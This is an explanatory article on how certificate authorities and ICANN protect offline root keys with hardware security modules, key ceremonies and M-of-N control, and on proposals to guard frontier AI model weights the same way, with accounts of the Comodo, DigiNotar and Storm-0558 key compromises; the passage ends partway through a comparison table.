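# Offline root keys and hardware security modules as a model for protecting AI model weights

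## What are signing keys, hardware security modules and model weights?

A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites. It relies on a secret number called the root key, and a thief who copied this key could impersonate almost any website. Certificate authorities therefore keep the root key offline, inside a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module (HSM). Developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, also need to keep their models' weights secret. The weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Security researchers have proposed protecting weights with hardware modelled on the HSM.

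### Keys, signatures and certificates

Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys. A key is a large number that a cryptographic algorithm takes as an input. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The two keys are mathematically related, but nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one.

The private key can produce a digital signature. To sign a message *m*, software first computes its hash *H(m)*, a short value of fixed length. Finding two messages with the same hash is infeasible, so the hash can stand in for the message. The signing algorithm then combines the hash with the private key *sk*:

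*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H(m)*)

Anyone with the matching public key *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *H(m)*, *s*). The check succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed that exact message. According to the glossary of NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), a retired draft from the US standards agency, a signature proves who signed the data and that nobody has changed them since, and it prevents the signer from later denying having signed. The verifier never needs the private key, and a properly made signature does not reveal it. On P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, a private key takes up only 32 bytes and a signature only 64.

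A public key does not show whose it is, and certificates fill that gap. A certificate is a small file that contains a name, the public key belonging to that name, and the signature of a trusted party over both. When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser works its way along a chain of them:

1. The bank's server sends two certificates. One ties the bank's web address to the bank's public key, and the certificate authority signed it with a subordinate key, which is the kind of key that does the daily signing online. The other certificate describes the subordinate key, and the authority signed that one with its root key.
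2. The browser checks that the address in the bank's certificate matches the address the customer asked for, and that the certificate has not expired.
3. The browser takes the subordinate public key from the second certificate and uses it to verify the signature on the bank's.
4. To verify the signature on the second certificate, the browser needs the root public key. It does not accept this from the server. It looks in a list of roots that came with the browser or the operating system.
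5. The server signs fresh data from the current connection with the bank's private key. Certificates are public and anyone can copy one, so this step shows that the server holds the key as well as the file.

No other key signs the root key. Browsers trust it because it is on their list, and they trust every other key in the chain because of the root. A thief with the root private key could sign a new subordinate key, use that key to certify a false site under any name, and pass the signature checks in every browser that lists the root. The certificate authority needs the root key only occasionally, to sign another subordinate key or a similar document, so it can keep the key offline for most of the year.

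### How a hardware security module works

Signing on an ordinary computer puts the private key into the machine's memory, where malicious software or a dishonest administrator can copy it. Banks faced this problem early. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* traces the HSM to the 1970s, when Mikhail Atalla had the idea of a black box for managing bank card PINs. Bankers came to think that commercial operating systems would never protect PINs well enough, particularly from the bank's own staff, and moved PIN management into separate hardware.

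The nShield 5s, a circuit board that plugs into a server, is a current example of a hardware security module. According to Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026), it handles encryption, signing and key management for other applications, including certificate systems, and does not let anyone import or export a private key in plaintext.

A typical HSM generates the key internally from its own source of random numbers, and no person ever sees the key. When an application needs a signature, it authenticates to the HSM, specifies the key and sends the hash. The HSM computes the signature internally and returns only the result. An intruder who takes over the application can therefore request signatures while the access lasts but cannot copy the key and keep signing elsewhere, and this protection is most of the value of an HSM.

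A key stored in only one device would be lost if that device failed. HSMs can therefore export an encrypted backup of a key, which is useless without a second key that the owner keeps in another module. The alternative is split knowledge, which NIST defines as dividing a key into components that individually reveal nothing about it. Separate people hold the components, and a module can recombine them.

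Manufacturers improved the physical protection of HSMs as attackers found ways around it. In early HSMs, the power supply to the key memory ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys. Attackers could cut through the casing instead, so manufacturers cast the core in epoxy, which patient attackers scraped away. The IBM 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, had a membrane with four overlapping zig-zag conductors around its core, and cutting any of them was meant to erase the keys. Erasure could also fail. One security module had run for years with the same master keys, and when researchers powered it up again, about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to the values of the old keys. Below about −20°C, some memory chips keep their contents for several seconds without power, so the better modules also have temperature alarms.

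Anderson and his students attacked the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and got in through its commands, but never found a way through its hardware. Most owners ran a particular banking application on the device, and Anderson and Mike Bond discovered that a programmer with access to the host computer could make the module leak PINs or keys by sending it a series of commands. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a programming error in another manufacturer's HSM and used it to load their own firmware, which let them download all the module's secrets. The commands a module accepts therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as its casing, especially if the module does more complicated work than signing.

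### What the FIPS 140-3 levels certify

Buyers usually judge an HSM by its rating under FIPS 140-3, the US government standard that NIST published as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). The vendor has an accredited laboratory test the module, and a joint programme of NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security validates the result. The standard has four levels. Its own text is short and refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for the detailed requirements, but the retired NIST draft of 2009 describes the idea behind each level in plain terms:

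| Level | Main physical requirement | Other additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components, no specific physical protection | At least one approved cryptographic function |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show evidence of tampering | Operators authenticate by role |
| 3 | A high probability of detecting and responding to physical access, for instance by erasing keys when a cover opens | Operators authenticate as individuals; keys enter and leave only encrypted or split |
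| 4 | A complete protective envelope, with immediate erasure on penetration from any direction | Multi-factor authentication; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

The nShield 5s has an overall rating of Level 3, which is also the minimum that the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets for devices encrypting traffic between an AI developer's most secure sites. The draft also calls for two such devices in line, from different suppliers. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set 22 September 2026 as the date for moving all certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list, although agencies may keep using the modules they cover in existing systems.

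This kind of certificate shows only that a specific version of a module met specific requirements in a laboratory. The owner may still have configured the module badly, or the surrounding system may be unsafe, and NIST states that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". A module's overall level also may not cover every type of attack. Entrust lists non-invasive security as not applicable for the nShield 5s, so the module's Level 3 rating is not evidence that it resists attacks such as recovering a key from its power consumption. Anderson adds that under earlier versions of the standard there was a huge gap between Levels 3 and 4, and that experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack.

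The standard covers modules that protect sensitive but unclassified information, and NIST gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of the intended adversaries. NIST describes the main goal of a security system as making any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. The possible gain from stealing a frontier model's weights is very large.

### Weights, training and inference

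A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and models, Thiergart (2025) describes the weights as "massive matrices", meaning large rectangular tables of numbers.

Training sets their values. At the start they are random. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A loss *L* measures how badly the model did: the lower the probability it gave to the token that really came next, the higher the loss. The training software then calculates, for each weight *w*, how a small change in that weight would affect the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

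*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens on thousands of accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic. They then train the model further so that it follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. This later training changes the same weights rather than adding a separate safeguard, so more training can remove the refusals.

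Running the finished model is called inference. The system converts a user's text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by one matrix of weights after another, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred passes through the weights, though some designs use only a selected part of them for each token. In ordinary systems, the weights must stay unencrypted in the accelerators' memory the whole time, because the chips cannot compute with encrypted weights.

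### What a thief gains

The research organisation RAND (2024) focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on the weights because they combine all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into making the model. A rival who doesn't steal the weights has to assemble all of these to produce an equivalent model. The report cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of an earlier generation. A thief needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the fixed structure into which the weights fit. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

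The most obvious gain from stealing model weights is free use of an expensive product, but Thiergart considers this the less serious part of the damage. Once the weights are on someone else's machines, that person can remove the safety training, and the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what. The developer's monitoring and account bans do not apply to a stolen copy.

Stolen weights can also save a competitor research time, though how much is harder to establish. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. It argues that stealing the insights behind these gains could give an adversary years of progress. Weights can reveal only some of those insights, and a thief would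 need chips, data and skilled engineers to build on them. The model itself is a more certain gain because the thief can use it immediately.

### Attacker tiers and security levels

How much protection weights need depends on who is trying to take them. RAND sorts attacks into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for a system that can withstand each tier. Each tier sets a rough ceiling for a single operation and includes the capacities of the tiers below it. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to stop their attackers, but says only that one could plausibly make that claim for SL5.

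| Tier | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers seeking easy targets | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops syndicates and insiders |
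| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state infrastructure and legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most of their standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise | SL5: plausibly stops most of these operations |

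### The proposal

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach and recommended, among other remedies, developing devices like HSMs with an interface specialised for machine learning. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked such a device, a tamper-proof "secure weight module", as the eighth most important piece of work in AI security.

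The strongest version of the proposal treats a frontier model's weights as a certificate authority treats its root key. The developer would keep them offline in tamper-resistant hardware that never releases them in readable form. Staff would use them only in scripted, witnessed sessions called key ceremonies, and only under M-of-N control, which requires at least M of N designated people to take part in any action. For daily work, the developer would use something less valuable that it could replace if it were stolen.

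## How do certificate authorities work with a root key that stays offline?

A certificate authority sets up its offline root key and online subordinate keys in six steps:

1. Staff install a new HSM in a secured room, and the HSM generates the root key pair.
2. The HSM uses the new private key to sign a certificate for its own public key. The authority sends this root certificate to the makers of browsers and operating systems and asks them to add it to their lists.
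3. A second HSM generates a subordinate key pair. Staff carry the public key to the root HSM on portable media, along with a signature proving that the second HSM holds the private key.
4. The root HSM signs a certificate for the subordinate public key. It also signs a revocation list, which names any subordinate certificates that browsers should stop accepting.
5. Staff switch off the root HSM, seal it and lock it in a safe.
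6. The second HSM stays online and signs customers' certificates automatically.

The authority takes the root HSM out of the safe again when it needs another subordinate key or a fresh revocation list. AppViewX's *Offline Root CA*, a guide from a certificate software vendor, advises issuing a root revocation list that is valid for a year. An authority that needs no new subordinate keys could therefore use its root key on only one day a year.

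An intruder in the online systems can misuse a subordinate key but cannot reach the root key. The authority can then revoke the subordinate certificate and sign a new one, and browser makers do not have to change their lists of trusted roots.

### What the industry rules require

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organisation of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the minimum rules in its *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), which reached version 2.2.9 in August 2026. The rules are binding on certificate authorities only because browser makers adopt and enforce them.

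Section 6.1.1.1, *CA Key Pair Generation*, covers the first step. To generate a root key, the authority must write a script and follow it. A qualified auditor must witness the whole process or have a video of it, then issue a report on whether the authority followed its ceremony and kept the key confidential. The same rules apply when the authority certifies a subordinate key for an unrelated company. For the authority's own subordinate keys, the Forum only recommends the script and the witness or video. Every key must be generated in a physically secured room by more than one trusted person, using split knowledge.

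Under the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the authority must also keep its private keys in a module validated to at least FIPS 140 Level 3 or an equivalent international rating. A root certificate may last about 8 to 25 years. The shortest-lived certificates are those for websites, whose keys are used most often and sit on customers' own servers. A website certificate issued today may last at most 200 days, and that limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

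The duty to keep the root offline has become less explicit. *Management, Operational, and Physical Controls*, section 5 of the Baseline Requirements, incorporates the Forum's separate network rules in full. An earlier version of those rules, *Network Security Controls*, required authorities to keep root systems "in an offline state or air-gapped from all other networks". The *Latest Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025), compulsory since November 2025, instead requires root systems to be on physically separate networks from everything else, and at least two people to authenticate before anyone gains physical access. Its definitions cover root systems that are "Air-Gapped and otherwise". An authority could apparently comply by running its root on a small isolated network, so switching the root off and locking it away exceeds the minimum.

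### The key that signs the DNS root zone

The best-documented offline root key belongs to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Programs called resolvers look up these names, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that let resolvers detect forged answers. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists the servers responsible for .org, .com and every other ending.

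The internet's domain name system follows the same pattern without a certificate authority. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, holds the root key, officially called the key signing key (KSK), and its IANA staff look after it. Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone, signs the zone's contents with a subordinate key, the zone signing key. Resolvers come with the root public key installed, much as browsers come with a list of root certificates.

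Verisign normally changes the zone key every three months, and ICANN uses the root key to sign the new public key. Verisign holds the private zone key, while ICANN holds the private root key. Verisign can sign the zone every day without ICANN, but its authority to do so expires unless ICANN renews it.

### Two sites and nine people

ICANN keeps the root key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes seven tiers of physical protection. The fourth tier is the ceremony room, and the fifth is a cage that people can enter only from that room. The cage contains two safes, one for the HSMs and one for safe deposit boxes that hold the credentials to activate them.

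The procedure divides access among the following roles:

| Role | People | What they control | Minimum present to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 per site | Runs the ceremony; holds the guard key needed for every deposit box | 1 |
| Internal witness | At least 2 per site | Attests that the ceremony followed the procedure | 2 |
| Equipment safe controller | 2 per site | Combination of the safe with the HSMs | 1 |
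| Credentials safe controller | 2 per site | Combination of the safe with the deposit boxes | 1 |
| Crypto officer | 7 per site | Key to one deposit box | 3 |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 for both sites | One share of the key that decrypts backups | 0 |
| System administrator | At least 2 per site | Technical repairs and door-access codes | 1 |

A signing ceremony needs at least nine people. The administrator cannot enter the ceremony room without a witness and does not know either safe combination. The safe controllers know the combinations but cannot enter without an escort. A crypto officer's deposit box opens only with both the officer's key and the administrator's guard key.

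Crypto officers and share holders come from the technical internet community and do not work for ICANN or Verisign. No contract obliges them to attend. The locks alone would not stop ICANN's staff from acting without them, because staff may force a box open in a witnessed ceremony if an officer's key is unavailable. The officers' keys therefore make it difficult to use the root key secretly, but this protection depends on the witnesses as much as on the locks.

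### M-of-N control and secret sharing

The table contains two examples of M-of-N control. Any three of the seven crypto officers at a site can authorise the HSM to sign, and any five of the seven share holders can restore the storage master key, which encrypts the backups of the root key. An M-of-N rule still works with up to N − M people missing and stays secure with up to M − 1 people dishonest. Signing can therefore proceed with four officers missing and is secure against two dishonest ones, while the figures for recovery are two missing and four dishonest. Recovery probably should have the stricter rule, because anyone with five shares and an encrypted backup could decrypt the root key outside any ceremony.

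The two rules also differ in whether they depend on the hardware. The HSM holds the complete root key and requires three crypto officers to approve its use, so a flaw in the HSM could defeat the rule. The officers' credentials do not contain pieces of the key. The recovery shares are pieces of a secret, and too few of them are useless even if the hardware is flawed.

Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret in 1979. To share a secret number *s* among several people so that any three can recover it, software picks two random numbers *a* and *b* and forms

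*f(x)* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

All arithmetic is modulo a prime number *p*, so only the remainder after dividing by *p* counts. The first person receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. Any three points determine the curve, and its value at zero is the secret.

Take *p* = 17, *s* = 5, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. The first three shares are 10, 2 and 15. Their holders can calculate

*s* = 3·*f*(1) − 3·*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 30 − 6 + 15 = 39

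Dividing 39 by 17 leaves a remainder of 5, which is the secret. The first two holders alone can work out only that the secret is the remainder when 24 + *f*(3) is divided by 17. Since *f*(3) could be any number from 0 to 16, the secret could be too, and no amount of computing power would narrow it down. A real system uses a far larger prime. For other values of M, the highest power of *x* is M − 1, so a five-of-seven split uses a curve of degree four.

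Each share of the storage master key is on a smartcard in tamper-evident packaging, and its holder keeps it in a bank deposit box or similar place. The holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares.

### A signing ceremony, step by step

The main document in a signing ceremony is the key signing request. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign prepares this file a month or two in advance. It divides the coming quarter into nine slots of about ten days and lists the public keys for each slot. IANA's procedure then runs as follows:

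1. IANA staff calculate a SHA-256 hash of the file and compare it with Verisign's over a separate channel, such as the telephone. An attacker who altered the file on its way would also have to interfere with that conversation.
2. On the day, the controllers open the two safes, and the crypto officers open their boxes with the administrator. Participants check the seals and serial numbers of the tamper-evident bags.
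3. Three officers' credentials activate the HSM.
4. The administrator loads the request from portable media. The signing software checks that every key set carries a signature from the matching private key, so nobody can slip in a public key without having the private one.
5. The participants make sure the request is genuine. Either the software traces it to Verisign's previous request, or a Verisign representative whom they know reads out the hash.
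6. The HSM signs the key sets. The administrator exports the signatures and deactivates the HSM.
7. The equipment and credentials go into signed and sealed bags and back into the safes before anyone may leave.

Each signature is valid for 21 days, and a new one takes over about every ten days, so consecutive signatures overlap by about 11 days. Verisign publishes them in turn throughout the quarter while the root key stays in the safe. IANA must hold the ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter begins, which leaves time for another attempt if something fails.

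One crypto officer describes the ceremonies in *Signing the root in public* (2025), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. The community representatives never handle the key material. They watch ICANN's staff carry out the script and check the seals. Every ceremony ends with a review, which has led to changes as small as adding a plastic shield to hide an SD card's contacts. A failed safe lock once delayed a ceremony by two days.

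### The 2026 ceremonies

IANA publishes the materials for each ceremony. Four took place in 2026, and the pages *Root KSK Ceremony 60*, *Root KSK Ceremony 61*, *Root KSK Ceremony 62* and *Root KSK Ceremony 63* list their dates and tasks:

| Ceremony | Date | Site | Signed zone keys for | HSM work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11 February | El Segundo | April to June 2026 | Introduced backup HSM 3W |
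| 61 | 30 April | Culpeper | July to September 2026 | Destroyed HSMs 5E and 6E |
| 62 | 12 August | El Segundo | October to December 2026 | Destroyed HSMs 5W and 6W |
| 63 | 12 November | Culpeper | January to March 2027 | Acceptance testing |

An HSM could be compromised before it reaches the safe, so when a new one arrives, staff compare its serial number and the number on its sealed bag with details the manufacturer sent separately. They then load the storage master key and the encrypted backup, and have the module sign a duplicate request to show that it works. When staff retire a module, they erase it and verify the erasure. The procedure makes physical destruction optional, but IANA destroyed all four retired modules in 2026 and published certificates of destruction for their critical components. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, a list of every ceremony, shows that these modules had entered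 service between 2019 and 2022.

For each 2026 signing ceremony, the public record includes the proposed script, the copy annotated during the ceremony, footage from three audit cameras, and logs from the signing software, the computer and the HSM. IANA also publishes the signing computer's operating system, with a hash, so outsiders can examine the software. IANA (2026) reported that the root key had passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions. A clean audit is good evidence that staff followed the controls, but it cannot rule out an undetected flaw in the HSM.

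### Replacing the root key

Resolvers worldwide have the root public key installed, so ICANN cannot replace it until they have a way to trust the new one. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, ICANN publishes the new public key in the root zone under the old key's signature. A resolver that supports automatic updates adds the new key to its trusted list after the key has appeared there for a required period, in practice 30 days. Other resolvers get the new key through software updates or from their operators.

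ICANN has replaced the root key twice. Wessels and Arends (2026), who work for Verisign and ICANN, recount that the organisations planned the first change for October 2017 but postponed it because some resolvers' reports of which keys they trusted were contradictory. The change went ahead in October 2018 with a few disruptions.

Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, gives the timetable for the second change, from KSK-2017 to KSK-2024:

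- **April 2024:** ICANN generated the new key at one site, and imported it at the other in July.
- **11 January 2025:** The new key appeared in the root zone.
- **10 February 2025:** Resolvers with automatic updates began to trust it.
- **11 October 2026:** The new key took over the signing.
- **11 January 2027:** ICANN plans to revoke the old key.
- **22 March 2027:** ICANN plans to remove the old key from the root zone.

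ICANN announced on 15 October that it had completed the October switch to the new key as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing them. Some trouble was to be expected, because validating resolvers without the new key would fail to look up names from the day of the switch. Wessels and Arends found that about 500 days after the key's publication, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted it, but their figure does not cover resolvers that send no reports.

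ICANN had also prepared for the switch to fail. At the August ceremony, the HSM signed four alternative sets of responses for the following quarter. They covered moving to the new key, returning to the old key after the switch, postponing the switch, and a longer retreat to an earlier stage. Verisign could therefore have gone back to the old key without anyone travelling to a safe. This is no longer possible once the old key is revoked, because a revoked key must not reappear as valid.

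### Hardware, travel and jurisdiction

KSK-2024 was ICANN's second attempt at a successor. Staff generated KSK-2023 in April 2023 and imported it at the second site in July, but the manufacturer's support for the HSM model that held it came to an end, and the key would have stayed in use after that. ICANN abandoned KSK-2023, moved to HSMs from a different vendor and generated KSK-2024 in those. KSK-2023 never signed the root zone, so users noticed nothing, but the choice of HSM delayed the replacement by a year.

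The pandemic caused a longer delay. ICANN had intended to change the root key every three years, with the second change due in 2021, but the community representatives could not travel. Zone keys still needed signatures every quarter, so ICANN signed further ahead. The ceremonies in April 2020 and February 2021 each covered three quarters, and ICANN held no signing ceremony in the nearly ten months between them. Normal ceremonies resumed in 2022.

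Signing ahead creates valid signatures long before anyone needs them. IANA's disaster procedure requires staff to withhold these signatures and store them encrypted or in sealed bags. A thief who took only the signatures could not forge DNS records, since that would also require Verisign's private zone key. The risk is much smaller than that of losing the root key, but it grows with the period each ceremony covers.

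The pandemic also showed that the usual argument for M-of-N control is weaker when keyholders can all be absent for the same reason. If each of the seven crypto officers had an independent one-in-five chance of missing a ceremony, fewer than three would attend only about once in 200 ceremonies, but travel restrictions kept them away all at once. The crypto officer who wrote for APNIC is similarly concerned that a government restriction could keep foreign representatives out of both sites, since both are in the United States. The officer asks whether ICANN should add a site elsewhere, perhaps near its offices in Geneva or Singapore.

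### The proposed change of algorithm

The next replacement will also change the type of key. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* would replace RSA, the algorithm in use since 2010, with ECDSA on the P-256 curve. ICANN would generate the new root key in 2027 and finish destroying the old one in 2030. For about two years, the root zone would carry signatures under both algorithms so resolvers could keep using RSA until they trusted the new key.

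Double signatures make DNS answers larger. Many answers over 1,232 bytes would not fit in a single message, so resolvers would have to repeat the query over a slower type of connection. To save space, ICANN plans to shorten the RSA zone key from 2,048 to 1,536 bits during the change, while keeping the root key at its current length.

The shorter key was the main point of dispute in ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). Several of the 12 submissions objected that it would lower the security level from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96, so an attack would take thousands of times less work. ICANN replied that each zone key is exposed for only about 110 days, which is too short to break it with current capabilities. In May 2026, ICANN decided to proceed as proposed.

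ICANN's reply depends on being able to replace a zone key quickly. A key that is useless after a few months only has to resist attack for that long, while a root key has to last for years. But the shorter key length would stay in use for about three years, so the reply also assumes that factoring methods won't improve too much in that time. ICANN's security advisers supported the shorter key and asked for an independent estimate of what an attack would cost.

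Some commenters also objected to the alternative sets of signatures, because an attacker might obtain an unused set and replay it after ICANN had moved on to other signatures. ICANN replied that it already prepares such sets under established controls and that it would consider the concern.

### The properties that make the pattern work

Six properties of signing keys make this arrangement possible:

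1. The secret is tiny. An RSA private key takes up a kilobyte or two. It fits in a small sealed device, and a courier can carry an encrypted backup in a bag.
2. The root key has to work only rarely. Four ceremonies a year are enough for the DNS, so ICANN can afford to assemble at least nine people each time. This would be impossible if every lookup needed the root key.
3. The root key can delegate its authority. One signature allows a subordinate key to act for weeks or years, and resolvers and browsers accept that key's signatures without contacting the root.
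4. The HSM can use the key without disclosing it, since it releases only the signature.
5. The operator can replace the keys. Verisign's zone key normally changes every quarter. Replacing the root takes years when ICANN does it gradually, but once a resolver has processed the revocation, it rejects the old key's signatures, even if a thief has a copy.
6. The operator can give the public evidence of how it uses the key. Each use is a short, scheduled event, so witnesses and cameras can cover all of it, and numbered seals provide evidence about the months in between.

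## What can be done after a root key or a set of weights is stolen?

ICANN replaces its root key on a schedule it announces well in advance, but after a break-in, a key's owner has to react within days, often without knowing what the intruder took. Comodo and DigiNotar, two certificate authorities attacked in 2011, kept their keys in HSMs and still issued false certificates. In 2023, a group known as Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read government email.

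### Comodo, March 2011

Comodo let partner companies check customers' identities and order certificates on their behalf. On 15 March 2011, an attacker took over a user account at one partner, created a new login and ordered nine certificates for names that included Google, Yahoo and Skype login pages. Comodo's systems treated the orders as genuine and signed the certificates, so the attacker didn't need to extract a key. Comodo's own *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) states that nobody compromised the keys in its HSMs.

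An internal check caught the false certificates almost immediately, and Comodo revoked all nine. The attacker definitely received one of them, but Comodo's servers were already reporting it as revoked when it was first tested. Comodo told Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the following evening. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), Mozilla decided not to rely on revocation alone, so it built a list of the bad serial numbers into Firefox and released the update on 22 March. Mozilla kept quiet about the attack until then because it feared that attackers would block the update, but later called its silence the wrong decision.

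Comodo had signed the nine certificates directly with a root key. If it had used a separate subordinate key for each partner, browser makers could have rejected everything from the affected partner without harming Comodo's other customers. Mozilla asked Comodo to adopt that arrangement.

### DigiNotar, summer 2011

The attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, went much further. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed it for the Dutch interior ministry:

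- **17 June:** The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers.
- **1 July:** By tunnelling through other compromised machines, the intruder reached the network segment that held the certificate servers.
- **10 July:** After eight days of attempts, the intruder issued the first false certificate.
- **19 July:** Staff repaired a routine check that compared issued certificates with office records. It revealed a mismatch, and DigiNotar began revoking the false certificates it could find.
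- **28 August:** An internet user in Iran reported that the Chrome browser was rejecting Google's certificate. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites.
- **29 August:** DigiNotar revoked the false Google certificate, which it had missed in July.

The intruder at DigiNotar controlled all eight certificate servers, but could issue certificates only with keys that were active in the HSM. Staff activated keys with smartcards, and the company had no records of when. Several servers had been signing revocation lists automatically, so their keys were active and open to misuse. The summary of the investigation does not mention any key leaving the HSM. The smartcard for one service, which issued certificates for electronic payments, had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

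Keeping the keys in an HSM only partly limited the damage at DigiNotar, because certificates the HSM had already signed remained valid until they expired or someone revoked them. The last traces of the intruder in the network date from 24 July, but someone used the false Google certificate against Iranian users for weeks in August. Browsers at 298,140 internet addresses checked the certificate with DigiNotar's server, and 95% of those addresses were in Iran. If DigiNotar had found and revoked the certificate in July, many of those browsers would probably have rejected it.

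DigiNotar could not produce a complete list of false certificates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531, but the intruder controlled the servers that held the logs and had tampered with the logs. The software might also have been able to produce false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as real ones. As a result, nobody could rely on any certificate from those servers.

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar's root from its products completely. The company had known of the problem for six weeks without telling Mozilla, the extent of the breach was unknown, and attackers were already using the fraudulent certificates. Mozilla at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, but ended the exemption after the government withdrew its assurance that they were safe. Other browser makers also dropped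 DigiNotar, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) describes an update that kept the DigiNotar certificates on file and marked them as distrusted. Deleting the root had turned out not to be enough, because a browser could still have traced a DigiNotar certificate to a root it trusted if another certificate authority had also signed DigiNotar's key.

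### Microsoft and Storm-0558, 2023

When someone signs in to a Microsoft account, an identity service issues a token, a small signed file that other services use to identify the user. Anyone with the private signing key can forge tokens for other people's accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US investigation, Storm-0558 obtained such a key and used it to enter mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. The group, which the Board linked to China, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

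Microsoft had created the key in 2016, for consumer accounts only. Microsoft's *Secure Identities* describes the manual procedure of the time, in which an engineer generated a key pair from a secure workstation and then moved the private key into encrypted storage. Microsoft planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. Later that year, it stopped replacing consumer keys because the manual process had contributed to a major outage. It also had no automatic warning about old keys. The 2016 key was therefore still valid in 2023, and a separate programming flaw allowed it to open business and government accounts as well.

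The State Department noticed strange access to its mail on 15 June 2023, a month after the first known activity. It had written its own alert for a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Microsoft initially suspected ordinary stolen credentials. The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June and discovered the forged tokens on 26 June, so the order of events is unclear.

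Invalidating the key quickly cut off Storm-0558's access, and the group turned to phishing almost at once to regain it. The group also kept trying to use the invalidated key. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with that key, so any token signed with it must have come from the group, which helped Microsoft identify its targets.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but never established how or when the key was taken. In September 2023, it said that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, but it later admitted that it had found no dump containing the key. The Board considered an unexplained loss far more serious than an explained one, because the owner cannot tell whether the weakness still exists. It recommended that cloud companies keep logs of access to such keys for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards.

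Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company has since moved its token signing keys into HSMs and now replaces the keys automatically. Microsoft had earlier planned to replace every key at least every four weeks. The Board recommended both HSM storage and automatic key replacement to all cloud companies, though it accepted that traditional HSMs may not be practical at some scales.

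| Incident | What happened to the key | Time until detection | How trust ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo | Misused through a partner's account | Almost immediate | Revocation, then a blocklist in browsers a week later |
| DigiNotar | Misused while active in the HSM | 9 days after the first false certificate, 32 after the break-in | Partial revocation, then removal of the root |
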